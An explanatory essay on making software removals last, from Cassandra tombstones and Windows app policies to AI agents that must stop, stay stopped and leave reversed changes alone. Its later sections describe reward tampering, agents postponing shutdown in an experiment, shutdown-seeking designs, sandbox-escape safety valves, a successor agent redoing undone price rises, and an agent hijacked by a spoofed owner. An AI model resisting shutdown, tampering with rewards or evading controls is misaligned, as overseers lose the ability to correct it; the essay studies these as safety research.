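Databases that keep copies of the same data on several machines have a similar problem. *Tombstones*, a page in the documentation for the open-source database Apache Cassandra, calls deleted data that reappears a "zombie" and gives an example with three machines that hold the same value. One machine goes offline, and a user deletes the value from the other two. When the third machine returns, a routine repair copies the value back to them.

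To keep deleted data from returning, Cassandra writes a time-stamped marker, called a tombstone, when a user deletes data, and ignores any value older than the marker. If one of three machines misses the deletion, a repair copies the tombstone to that machine instead of copying the value back to the other two.

Tombstones take up disk space, so Cassandra lets them expire. The default lifetime is 864,000 seconds, which is exactly ten days, and a later clean-up may then erase them. A deleted item can therefore return if one machine stays offline for longer, say 14 days:

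| Day | Machines 1 and 2 | Machine 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Replace the item with a tombstone | Offline, still holds the item |
| 10 | The tombstone expires and a clean-up erases it | Offline, still holds the item |
| 14 | Hold neither the item nor any trace of the deletion | Returns with the item |
| Next repair | Receive the item again | Holds the item |

If the third machine had come back on day 9, it would have received the tombstone and the item would have stayed deleted.

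AxonOps, which supplies management tools for Cassandra, advises keeping tombstones longer than a machine's longest expected absence plus the interval between repairs. For an absence of 14 days and weekly repairs, that means more than 21 days. With the default retention period of ten days and weekly repairs, a machine should be away for less than three days. DataStax's *How is data deleted?* recommends running a repair whenever a machine recovers, but this helps only while the tombstones still exist. In the example, the repair after day 14 brings the item back.

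Cassandra also has an option to keep each tombstone until a repair has covered the data it marks. This is safer because nobody has to guess how long a machine might be offline, but tombstones pile up if the repairs never finish.

### How long a record must last and who may erase it

On a desktop computer, the out-of-date copy might be an old installer, a backup or the next major version of the operating system. It can turn up years after the removal, so no expiry date for the removal record is safe. A desktop program can keep these records indefinitely, because each takes a line of text and a person removes perhaps a few dozen programs, while a busy database may delete millions of items.

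The record also has to survive whatever brings the software back. A note in the program's own folder disappears when the user deletes the folder, and one in the system's settings may not survive a reset of the whole computer. Settings that restrict the data Windows sends are similar to removal records because they also record a refusal. Microsoft warns that administrators must apply them again after a user resets the PC, even if the user chose to keep their files.

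In the Cassandra database, any newer write to the same item overrides the tombstone, the marker that records a deletion. That works because a new write normally means that somebody wants the data. If a desktop updater's own reinstallation counted as a newer write, a record of the user's removal would not keep the software off the computer. Only a person entitled to decide what runs on the computer should be able to cancel that record.

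Creating a record needs the same protection. Otherwise malware could delete an antivirus program, record the deletion as the owner's wish and so prevent any repair.

### Debian's missing configuration files

Debian has long applied the same principle to configuration files. Its package tool, dpkg, stores a fingerprint of each file as the package last supplied it, so during an upgrade it can compare the old supplied version, the new one and the file on the disk. According to Debian's *Configuration file handling (from old Packaging Manual)*, if only the user or only the package's maintainer has changed the file, dpkg keeps the changed version. If both have changed it, dpkg asks the user.

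A simple restoring loop compares only the target with the disk. dpkg also uses a stored fingerprint as a record of what was there before, so it can distinguish a file that is new to the system from one that has gone missing. It does not replace the missing file because, according to the manual, a file's absence has an effect in some programs that would be hard for users to achieve in any other way.

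This rule was not always obvious to Debian's own developers. In 2002, Thomas Bushnell pointed out in *Bug#162120* (Bushnell and Srivastava, 2006) that packages commonly put deleted files back, and suggested that the policy allow it. On a Debian mailing list, Branden Robinson wrote that developers should respect users' wishes as far as they can discern them, and someone replied that there were good arguments both ways about deleted files. Manoj Srivastava closed the report in 2006 without changing the policy. By then, preserving deletions was "well established", and many people relied on it.

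By default, dpkg does not restore a configuration file that the user has deleted, even if the user deleted it by hand and recorded the decision nowhere else. But dpkg treats a missing file as a deliberate deletion, so it also leaves out files deleted by accident. In *Outsmarting dpkg's conffile handling*, Pashley describes reinstalling a package to recover files he had accidentally deleted, which stayed missing until he found the option that overrides the rule. A commenter on Launchpad, which hosts Ubuntu's bug reports, defends the rule because "Not there" is a valid choice by the user, but suggests that dpkg list each deleted file it is leaving out. Such a list would have saved Pashley some confusion while still respecting deliberate deletions.

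### Built-in apps in Windows

Windows 10 installed built-in apps such as Photos and Groove Music for each new user account. Winaero's *Prevent Windows 10 From Reinstalling Built-in Apps* reports that major updates brought these apps back after users removed them. Microsoft's remedy was to record each removal in the registry, the Windows settings database. In a support document quoted by Softpedia (2018), the company wrote that removing such an app creates a registry entry "that tells Windows not to reinstall or update that app" at the next Windows update.

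Windows creates no entry if the computer "isn't online" when an app is removed. "Online" here means that Windows is running, while "offline" refers to a stored image of the system, which an IT department may edit before installing it on many computers. The longer passage that Winaero quotes makes this clearer, because it describes removing apps from a mounted image file. Softpedia took "online" to mean connected to the internet and advised readers to have a connection when they removed apps.

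In *APPX Packages disabled in 1809 WIM* (2020), an anonymous administrator described removing all but about ten apps from an image of one version of Windows 10, only for removed apps to return after an upgrade to a later version. The removal was clearly deliberate, but this method left no record of it. A vendor that relies on records has to make sure that every way of removing the software creates one.

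The record also covers only Microsoft's own built-in apps, and only for user accounts created after the removal. Someone who removes an app this way keeps their own copy and has to uninstall it separately.

In October 2025 Microsoft introduced a stronger way for organisations to remove apps. *Policy-based removal of pre-installed Microsoft Store apps* (Allen, 2025) describes a policy that lets administrators choose which of 25 apps to remove, including Paint, Outlook and two versions of the AI assistant Copilot. The policy is off by default. Once an administrator turns it on, Windows applies it during a computer's first setup and when a user signs in after a system upgrade or a change to the policy.

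This policy is a restoring loop in reverse, because its target state lists apps that should be absent. Windows removes a listed app at the next sign-in after an upgrade, whether or not an earlier removal left a record. An administrator who wants the app back has to take it off the policy's list and then reinstall it.

The original policy worked only on version 25H2 of Windows 11 Enterprise and Education. Microsoft's *Dynamically remove apps from managed Windows 11 devices* (2026) announced in April that administrators could now name any preinstalled app of the Microsoft Store type for removal, and that the policy would also work on the older version 24H2. Neowin's *Microsoft gives IT admins new kill switch for pre-installed Windows 11 apps* notes that the policy still excludes system components. One administrator commented under Allen's post that the update had stopped an existing policy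 from applying correctly, so even a policy meant to make removal last needs testing after updates.

The restriction to Enterprise and Education editions is harder to justify. Allen told a commenter that Microsoft had no plan to offer the policy on Windows 11 Pro, which many small businesses use. Another commenter replied that about 80% of his customers had licences that included Pro. Small businesses on Pro and people at home can still uninstall apps and use the older registry entries, but they can't set Windows to check after each upgrade that the apps are gone.

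### Extensions in Chrome

Other programs can add extensions to Chrome. An antivirus program, for example, might leave an entry on the computer that names its extension. Google's *Use alternative installation methods* explains that Chrome scans these entries every time it starts and makes any necessary changes, which is a restoring loop. On Windows and macOS, the user must also confirm that they want the extension enabled.

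If the user later uninstalls the extension in Chrome, the browser puts it on a blocklist. The other program's entry remains, but Chrome now ignores it, and the extension can return only if someone installs it in the ordinary way. Google tells developers "you should respect that decision" when a user uninstalls their extension, but with the blocklist, Chrome doesn't rely on them to do so.

Much of this design's strength comes from Chrome keeping the record of removals and enforcing it against another company's software, whether or not that company agrees. Direct Revenue, by contrast, kept the record of its own adware's removals and counted only those made through its website. Google has been less strict with its own AI model, which Chrome could download again after a user deleted the file.

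### AI features in Firefox

When a record names only one component, a vendor can easily bypass it by accident. The record stops matching if the vendor renames the component or replaces it with a similar one. Firefox's AI controls, which Mozilla introduced in version 148 in February 2026, avoid this by letting users refuse a whole category.

When a user turns on "Block AI enhancements", Firefox hides its current generative AI features and blocks future ones by default, according to Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls*. It also deletes any models it has downloaded. The user can still allow a single feature, such as translation, and leave the rest blocked. Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* (2026) says that these choices "stay in place across updates".

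Firefox product manager stef added in *Try out AI controls in Firefox (Nightly)* that blocking a feature also erases any earlier agreement to use it. Otherwise, a forgotten agreement could count as permission to download the model again. An "available" feature downloads nothing until the user opts in.

Some early users of the controls disliked the confirmation screen that appears when someone blocks AI features, and one compared it to the tricks large technology companies use to discourage people from a choice. Others wanted AI off by default. Users might not expect that the block leaves out older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that rank or personalise content, and doesn't stop an extension from contacting an outside AI service. Mozilla decides which new features count as generative AI, so users still depend on its judgement.

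| Design | What creates the refusal | What it covers | How the software can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian | The file's absence, by whatever means | One configuration file | An explicit override |
| Windows registry entry | Removing the app while Windows is running | One built-in app, for new user accounts | Installing the app again |
| Windows policy | An administrator's choice | Selected apps on managed computers | Clearing the policy, then reinstalling |
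| Chrome extensions | Uninstalling in the browser | One extension | An ordinary installation |
| Firefox AI controls | A setting | Current and future generative AI features | Changing the setting |

### What else a lasting removal needs

A removal record keeps removed software from returning, but it doesn't remove a helper that the user never noticed. If several programs share a helper, uninstalling the last program that needs it should also remove the helper. Keeping a list of those programs' names is more reliable than counting them, because counts go wrong easily. If an installer runs twice and adds one each time, a single uninstallation lowers the count to one, and the helper stays forever. The helper should also check periodically that the listed programs still exist, as Chromium's updater does, since people may delete them without running an uninstaller.

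Google gives similar advice to companies whose software adds a Chrome extension. When a user uninstalls the software, the company should also delete the extension's entry so that Chrome removes the extension.

Another safeguard is to let a helper's permission to run expire. Suppose the permission lasts 30 days and the main program renews it whenever the user opens it. If the user deletes the main program, the helper stops working within 30 days, even if nobody knows it is there. Under such a rule, Zoom's web server would have shut down within a month instead of remaining active until the next meeting link. The renewal has to depend on something the user does, because a helper that can renew its own permission could keep running indefinitely.

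For removed software, the refusal should last but the permission should expire. Cassandra does the reverse by default, keeping data indefinitely and deletion markers for ten days, which is reasonable for a database because its main job is to keep data. Some helper programs do need long permissions. A backup program may run unnoticed for a year, and if it stopped in the second month, its owner might not find out until a disk failed. Such a program should ask for renewal before its permission ends.

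Finally, software should return only after a fresh decision about that particular software, such as installing an extension again from Chrome's store.

### A test for lasting removal

Vendors and outsiders can check all this without access to a program's code. Microsoft (2025) published a short version when it previewed its app-removal policy. Testers sign out and back in, check that the selected apps are gone and look for the removal in the system's log. They then check again after customising the system image and after resetting the PC. A more general test has five steps:

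1. **Remove.** List the program's files, background services and scheduled tasks, then remove it. Repeat the test for each way a user might do this, including deleting the files by hand.
2. **Restart.** Restart the computer and sign in, first with the same account and then with a new one.
3. **Update.** Install the next version of any program that included the removed component, and a major update of the operating system.
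4. **Wait.** Leave the computer connected and in ordinary use for longer than the longest interval at which anything checks for missing parts.
5. **Inspect.** Compare the computer with the original list, and check that nothing has switched a disabled component back on.

A removal test is most likely to go wrong because the tester doesn't wait long enough. Suppose a component has a 5% chance of returning on any given day. A tester who watches one computer for 14 days has a 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%, chance of not seeing it return. Waiting 60 days lowers that chance to about 5%. Watching ten computers for 14 days lowers it to less than 0.1%, if their chances are independent.

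Results from several test machines often aren't independent. Ten machines with too little free disk space for Chrome's AI model would all pass, whether or not the removal would last on a machine with enough space. Testers need to know the conditions under which the software returns and test on machines that meet them.

A program that never restores anything would pass the removal test, so testers should also damage the component on a second set of computers, for example by corrupting its file, and see whether the program repairs it. Finally, they should reinstall the software deliberately and check that this works and cancels the old refusal.

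### What European law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices. Where automatic security updates are appropriate, manufacturers must turn them on by default, with "a clear and easy-to-use opt-out mechanism". They must also explain how to turn off automatic installation and let users postpone updates temporarily. The Act therefore leaves the decision with the user, and an updater that switched itself back on after the user had opted out would be hard to reconcile with it.

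The Act also requires programs and configuration to be protected against changes "not authorised by the user". The drafters were presumably thinking of attackers, but a user's recorded refusal is part of the configuration too. On a broad reading, a manufacturer's own update shouldn't erase it. The Act also requires a way to reset a product to its original state and a way to permanently delete all data and settings. Unless the designer makes an exception, either could delete the removal records, and a reset could bring back the apps that came with the computer. For that reason, Microsoft's instruction to test removals after a reset is sensible.

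The Digital Markets Act has a more direct rule about removal, but it applies only to the largest platforms, which the act calls gatekeepers. The European Commission designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft as gatekeepers in September 2023. Under the act, a gatekeeper must let people "easily un-install any software applications" on its operating system, except those that are essential to the system or device and that other companies could not technically offer on their own.

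That duty doesn't mention reinstallation, but a separate article forbids gatekeepers to undermine their obligations by technical means or interface design, or to make users' choices unduly difficult. If a gatekeeper's system update kept restoring an app that people had uninstalled, the Commission would have a good argument that the gatekeeper was violating that article. The Commission wouldn't have to show that anybody meant to deceive, which California's reinstallation clause requires.

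The duty probably does little for someone who deletes Chrome's AI model, because the model is a component of an application, and on a Windows computer the operating system belongs to Microsoft, not Google. The rule doesn't cover smaller companies such as Zoom.

### When a refusal outlives its reason

Someone who turns off updates before a trip to save mobile data may forget to turn them back on. Two years later, their browser lacks every security fix released since the trip, partly because the software still follows the old setting.

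Removing an updater while keeping the program it maintains creates most of the risk to the owner and to others. A person who uninstalls a whole program for good loses its features but gains a little security, because attackers can no longer exploit it. The removal of a program can therefore last indefinitely with little harm to anyone else. The Windows registry entry combines an instruction not to reinstall the app with an instruction not to update it, even though the person who removed it may still have a copy. The Microsoft Store might keep that copy current, but a safer design would record a refusal to reinstall the app separately from a refusal to patch any remaining copy.

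For updaters, a reminder is better than silence or reinstatement. After a few months, the program can tell the user that updates are still off and ask whether to turn them back on. If the user says no, it should wait a good while before asking again, because someone who gives in after many reminders hasn't really made a new decision. An organisation can also refuse vulnerable machines access to its network until they are updated, which protects everyone else without changing the owner's computer.

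Fewer people would refuse updates if security fixes came without unwanted features. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to supply the two separately "where technically feasible", and that condition may matter. For instance, a user who turns off Chrome's AI model to avoid the writing aid may also lose some protection against scams.

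## What an agent must do to respect removal and reversal

By the time a user dismisses an AI agent, it may have spread its work across several accounts and other agents. A check that the program is gone from the user's computer would miss most of that. An agent that respects its user's decisions has three duties:

1. It stops when an authorised user tells it to, and so does everything working on its behalf.
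2. It stays stopped until an authorised user decides to start it again.
3. It leaves reversed changes reversed. Neither the agent nor a successor repeats a change that the user has undone, unless someone entitled to decide asks for it again.

An agent can fulfil one of these duties and fail the others. Most shutdown experiments test only whether it stops.

### A dismissed shop assistant

Suppose the owner of a small online shop uses an agent to answer e-mail and manage stock. In its first month, the agent sets up a nightly job that updates the stock counts and a Monday job that sends payment reminders. It passes work to two other agents, one that translates product pages and one that claims refunds from a delivery company. It stores the password for the shop's mailbox and an access key for the shop's payment service. It also edits the price list, raising 40 prices by 5% and correcting 12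 misspelt product names. Regular customers complain about the prices, so on Friday the owner dismisses the agent and restores the old price list.

| What the agent left | What must end | What the owner needs back | What a successor must not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled jobs | Both jobs, until she decides about each | A list of the jobs and what they do | Recreate a job she cancelled |
| Delegated work | The translations and refund claims | Unfinished pages and the state of each claim | Hand the work out again from old notes |
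| Stored credentials | The access they give | A list of the accounts involved | Use a copy it finds |
| Edited files | Any edits in progress | The files and a history of changes | Raise the 40 prices again |

If the agent stops on Friday but its reminders still go out on Monday, it hasn't fully stopped. Deleting both the reminders and the stock updates would also be a mistake, because the owner may want to keep the updates. If the agent pauses both jobs and gives her a list, she can decide which to keep. Deleting the stored password doesn't end the access it gives, because the refund agent may have a copy. The owner has to change the password, and the payment service has to cancel the key.

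On Tuesday the owner sets up a new agent and gives it the old one's folder. The task notes include an instruction to keep every price above a certain margin, so the new agent raises the 40 prices it finds below it. The old agent has stayed off and the new one has disobeyed no order, but the notes have acted like the target state of a restoring loop. A removal record, such as a line stating that the owner restored the old prices on Friday, would prevent this. The old agent couldn't have written that line if she dismissed it before restoring the file, so the program that runs the agents has to record the reversal.

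Some reversals are ambiguous. The owner probably didn't mean to bring back the 12 misspelt names when she restored the whole price list, so the new agent should ask before correcting them again. It should also raise the prices if she asks for that in the autumn, because her latest decision overrides her earlier one.

### Putting obedience above the task

Designers could try to train the agent to rank obedience above its work. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi, proves that a single reward cannot do this reliably. The proof rests partly on the agent's ability to tamper with its reward. For example, an agent might earn at most 1 point per step from honest work but 2.1 points per step forever by tampering. If each step's reward counts 90% as much as the one before, tampering is worth 2.1/(1 − 0.9) = 21 points and honest work at most 10, so the agent tampers.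 If its designers mistakenly gave a catastrophe a positive score, the agent will also pass through that catastrophe to reach a large enough reward.

The proof assumes that tampering is possible and earns more than twice the reward of any honest step. It therefore doesn't show that a single reward must fail where designers can rule tampering out.

Nayebi proposes five scores, in descending order of weight: waiting for a person's approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. One of his conditions is that the weight on waiting must exceed the sum of the weight on truthfulness, half the weight on reversibility and the most the task could be worth. Weights of 10, 6 and 5 satisfy this if the task is worth at most 1, because 6 + 2.5 + 1 is 9.5. If the designers have misjudged the task and it could be worth 3, the sum is 11.5 and the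 guarantee no longer holds. The agent still adds the five scores into one number, so its obedience depends on the designers setting a large enough margin. The single-round game in which he proves exact corrigibility also has no tampering action, so the proof doesn't show that these weights would prevent tampering.

Under this scheme, the agent does best by proposing each action and waiting for approval. The shop's owner would have to approve every e-mail, and she might soon approve them without reading. Nayebi gives an example in which a fully corrigible agent still does harm because a person approves everything, even though the action is worth −2 and stopping is worth −1.

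For longer tasks, he proves an upper limit on the chance that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. The limit is proportional to the errors in what the agent has learned and how it plans, but it rises steeply with the number of rounds. If each round's reward counts 40% as much as the one before, the limit for ten rounds is about 6,400 times the limit for one. The limit rises more slowly when later rewards count for more, but once each round's reward counts at least 50% as much as the one before, designers have to cap the rewards as well as give obedience more weight to meet the theorem's conditions. The real risk may be far below the limit, but a limit this loose offers little assurance about an agent that works for a month.

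The scheme requires any agent that the first one creates to inherit the same five scores. This would cover the translation agent if the shop's agent had built it, but not a refund agent that another company runs. Nayebi also proves that no general method can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but the check could miss a job that first runs next month.

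His model assumes that the agent stays off once it is turned off, but doesn't show how to keep it off. The model also has no term for a change that a person has undone.

### Agents that seek shutdown

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes making shutdown the agent's only final goal. People would block the agent's access to its off switch until it had done enough useful work. If they feared that the agent would learn to hack, they could lock the switch in a safe that only a hacker could open. An agent that learned to hack would then use that skill to switch itself off.

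The shop's agent would have no reason to resist dismissal on Friday, because it was working towards being dismissed. But it might misbehave to get dismissed sooner, for instance by setting absurd prices. Goldstein and Robinson suggest a slow shutdown, which leaves the agent on but with too little computing power for further manipulation. Misbehaving would then be a worse route to shutdown than doing the work. They also regard each failure as a safe chance to improve the design. That is reasonable for their example, an agent that draws disturbing pictures when asked for cute animals, but less so when the shop's agent has already overcharged customers.

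Whether a shutdown-seeking agent stays stopped depends on exactly what it has learned to seek. Goldstein and Robinson warn that an agent seeking temporary shutdown might first set up defences to stop people from disabling it permanently. Training might also produce an agent that tries to shut down as many times as possible, and that agent would have a reason to leave behind a scheduled job that restarts it.

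In "Shutdown-Seeking AI", Goldstein and Robinson expect a shutdown-seeking agent to give its helpers the same goal, because badly designed helpers would endanger it as they would people. But an agent that cares only about its own shutdown has no reason to care what its helpers do afterwards. Goldstein and Robinson also concede that the agent may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, and say their approach does not require corrigibility. The design would therefore give little help to an owner who wants to correct the agent and keep it.

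Conitzer proposes a similar design, which he calls a safety valve. It places the agent inside two nested sandboxes, barriers that limit what a program can reach. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, the outer one is as strong as possible, and the off switch is between them. For example, to guard against the agent gaining unrestricted internet access, the designers could tell it about a web page that opens the inner sandbox as soon as anyone visits it. An agent that gained such access would visit the page and switch itself off.

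Conitzer sketches a proof that developers using this method would never build a dangerous system. It needs four assumptions about every dangerous level of ability:

- A lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a system between those two levels before they try a stronger one.
- That system escapes and presses the switch immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

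Conitzer calls these assumptions strong. Developers may overlook a dangerous ability, or a new model may skip the intermediate level. An agent might also reach the switch only after people have come to depend on the agent, so he recommends puzzles that it solves either at once or never. The agent might also neglect its work while trying to escape, but Conitzer thinks designers can make giving up after a short attempt the better choice.

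The valve responds to the agent's capabilities rather than its user's requests, so it wouldn't help the shop's owner on Friday. It is meant for cases where nobody has noticed that the agent needs to be stopped. Conitzer presents it as an addition to other safety methods, and one of those would have to make the agent obey an ordinary dismissal.

### What the surrounding system has to do

The program around the model has to cancel the Monday reminders, which none of these proposals does. Perez points out that, whatever the model produces, people can stop that program by ordinary means, such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection. He concludes that stopping an agent must depend on controls the agent can't alter or circumvent. An agent with administrator rights over its own program would not meet that requirement.

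When the owner dismisses the agent, the program should first prevent it from creating anything new, or a new job might appear while the program is clearing the others. The program can then pause the existing jobs, tell the helpers to stop, cancel the credentials and watch for further activity. To find everything, the program needs its own list of which agent created each job and received each credential, because the dismissed agent's account of its work might be incomplete.

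The owner can cancel the refund agent's access to her shop, but only the company that runs the agent can end its process. Perez finds the same division in agentic AI generally. The developer, the business deploying the system and the infrastructure operator can each stop only part of it. He proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop a system at each point where someone could halt it, an emergency public power over the infrastructure, and backup channels in case a stop fails.

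Suppose an agent's work continues in four places, each with a stop control that works 95% of the time. If failures are independent, the chance of stopping everything is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Adding a second independent control at each place, where either one is enough, raises that chance to about 99%. The second control adds much less if the two share an administrator account, because one lost password could disable both.

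The program must also verify who is giving it instructions. Perez cites a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match an agent's owner's. The agent followed the stranger's instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and give him its administrative privileges. A signature check on the request could have prevented this. Handing work back needs at least as much care as stopping, because a mistaken stop can be temporary, but someone wrongly given access may copy a password within seconds.

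### When an abrupt stop does harm

The most practical objection to immediate obedience is that stopping can be dangerous. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a set order. US workplace safety law requires that even a court-ordered halt allow a "safe and orderly" shutdown, and machinery standards distinguish between cutting the power immediately and making a controlled stop.

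The shop has a smaller version of this problem. Suppose the agent is paying 80 customer refunds, and the order to stop arrives after it has made the 31st payment but before recording it. A successor that relies on the records will pay that customer again. To prevent this, the shop can give each refund a unique number in advance and have the payment service reject duplicates. The agent can then stop at any point without causing a double payment.

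Some work can't be made safe to interrupt in this way, so the agent may need a short closing period. The surrounding program should decide beforehand how long this period lasts and what the agent may do in it. For instance, it could allow the agent 60 seconds to complete its records but block any payments. If the agent decided when it was ready, it could postpone the stop to finish its task, as some models in the ShutdownMod experiment did. An emergency stop should skip the closing period, because an interruption that leads to a duplicate refund does less harm than letting the agent empty the account.

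Worrying too much about harmful stops can also cause harm. According to Perez, Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled when an escalator caught their clothing.

Even a well-planned stop may leave people without a service they need. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, which take days to recover. Perez therefore argues for fallbacks that don't depend on AI. For the shop, the owner answering her own e-mail may be enough of a fallback.

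### Conditions for starting again

To stay stopped, an agent also needs rules about who may restart it and when. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company frameworks on AI and found that none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

He describes one restart that did follow conditions. In June 2026 the US government pointed to a method of bypassing the safeguards on two of Anthropic's most capable models and ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from them. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It trained a filter that blocked the method, and access returned in stages, ending with a worldwide release on 1 July.

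The shop needs simpler conditions. Only the owner should be able to restart the agent, and only after she has changed the pricing instruction. It should restart with new credentials and with its scheduled jobs switched off until she selects the ones she wants. Loading a saved copy of the agent from Thursday would undo these changes, because the copy contains the old instruction and job list. A service that restarts agents after crashes should first check whether someone has dismissed the agent.

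### What developers have written

Microsoft has published the most direct rules, in a draft called the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. The draft is meant to guide model development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Microsoft AI opened it to public consultation in September with *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft places human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

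This is close to Nayebi's ordering, but it is stated in words instead of weights, so how firmly a model follows it will depend on the training. The rule about failing a task would also help with reversals if it covered the user's decisions. An agent that couldn't reach the target margin without raising the 40 prices again would then report that it had failed.

Anthropic already uses such a document in training. *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models and is the final authority on them. Anthropic acknowledges in it that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals" and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A business that deploys one of those specialised models therefore can't assume every provision applies to it.

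OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The company wants models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to "human intent and oversight". The shop's new agent is in such a situation, because nobody has told it what the restored price list means. A model that considered the owner's intent might ask her about the prices, which a model that only followed explicit orders would have no reason to do. But a model free to use its judgement could also decide that she would want the higher prices after all.

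These documents describe how models should behave. Perez instead examined companies' risk management frameworks, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. He found that no frontier developer's framework makes interruptibility a design commitment or provides for halting a model that is already running. The three frameworks named here include commitments to delay or withhold development or deployment. Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard includes the possibility of halting or discontinuing a system, but this is not binding.

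Perez's comparison doesn't include Anthropic's constitution, OpenAI's Model Spec or Microsoft's new draft, so these documents don't contradict his finding. They also can't fill the gap by themselves. A model trained to accept shutdown may stop as soon as the shop's owner tells it to, but someone still has to list the jobs, cancel the payment key and make sure the refund agent's operator receives the order to stop.

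Few laws require companies to do that work. Only seven of the 40 instruments in Perez's survey contain a binding requirement about stopping, and only three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system in operation. The EU's AI Act calls for high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts them "in a safe state". It doesn't specify who may order the halt or on what evidence. An assistant that answers a shop's e-mail would probably not count as high-risk.
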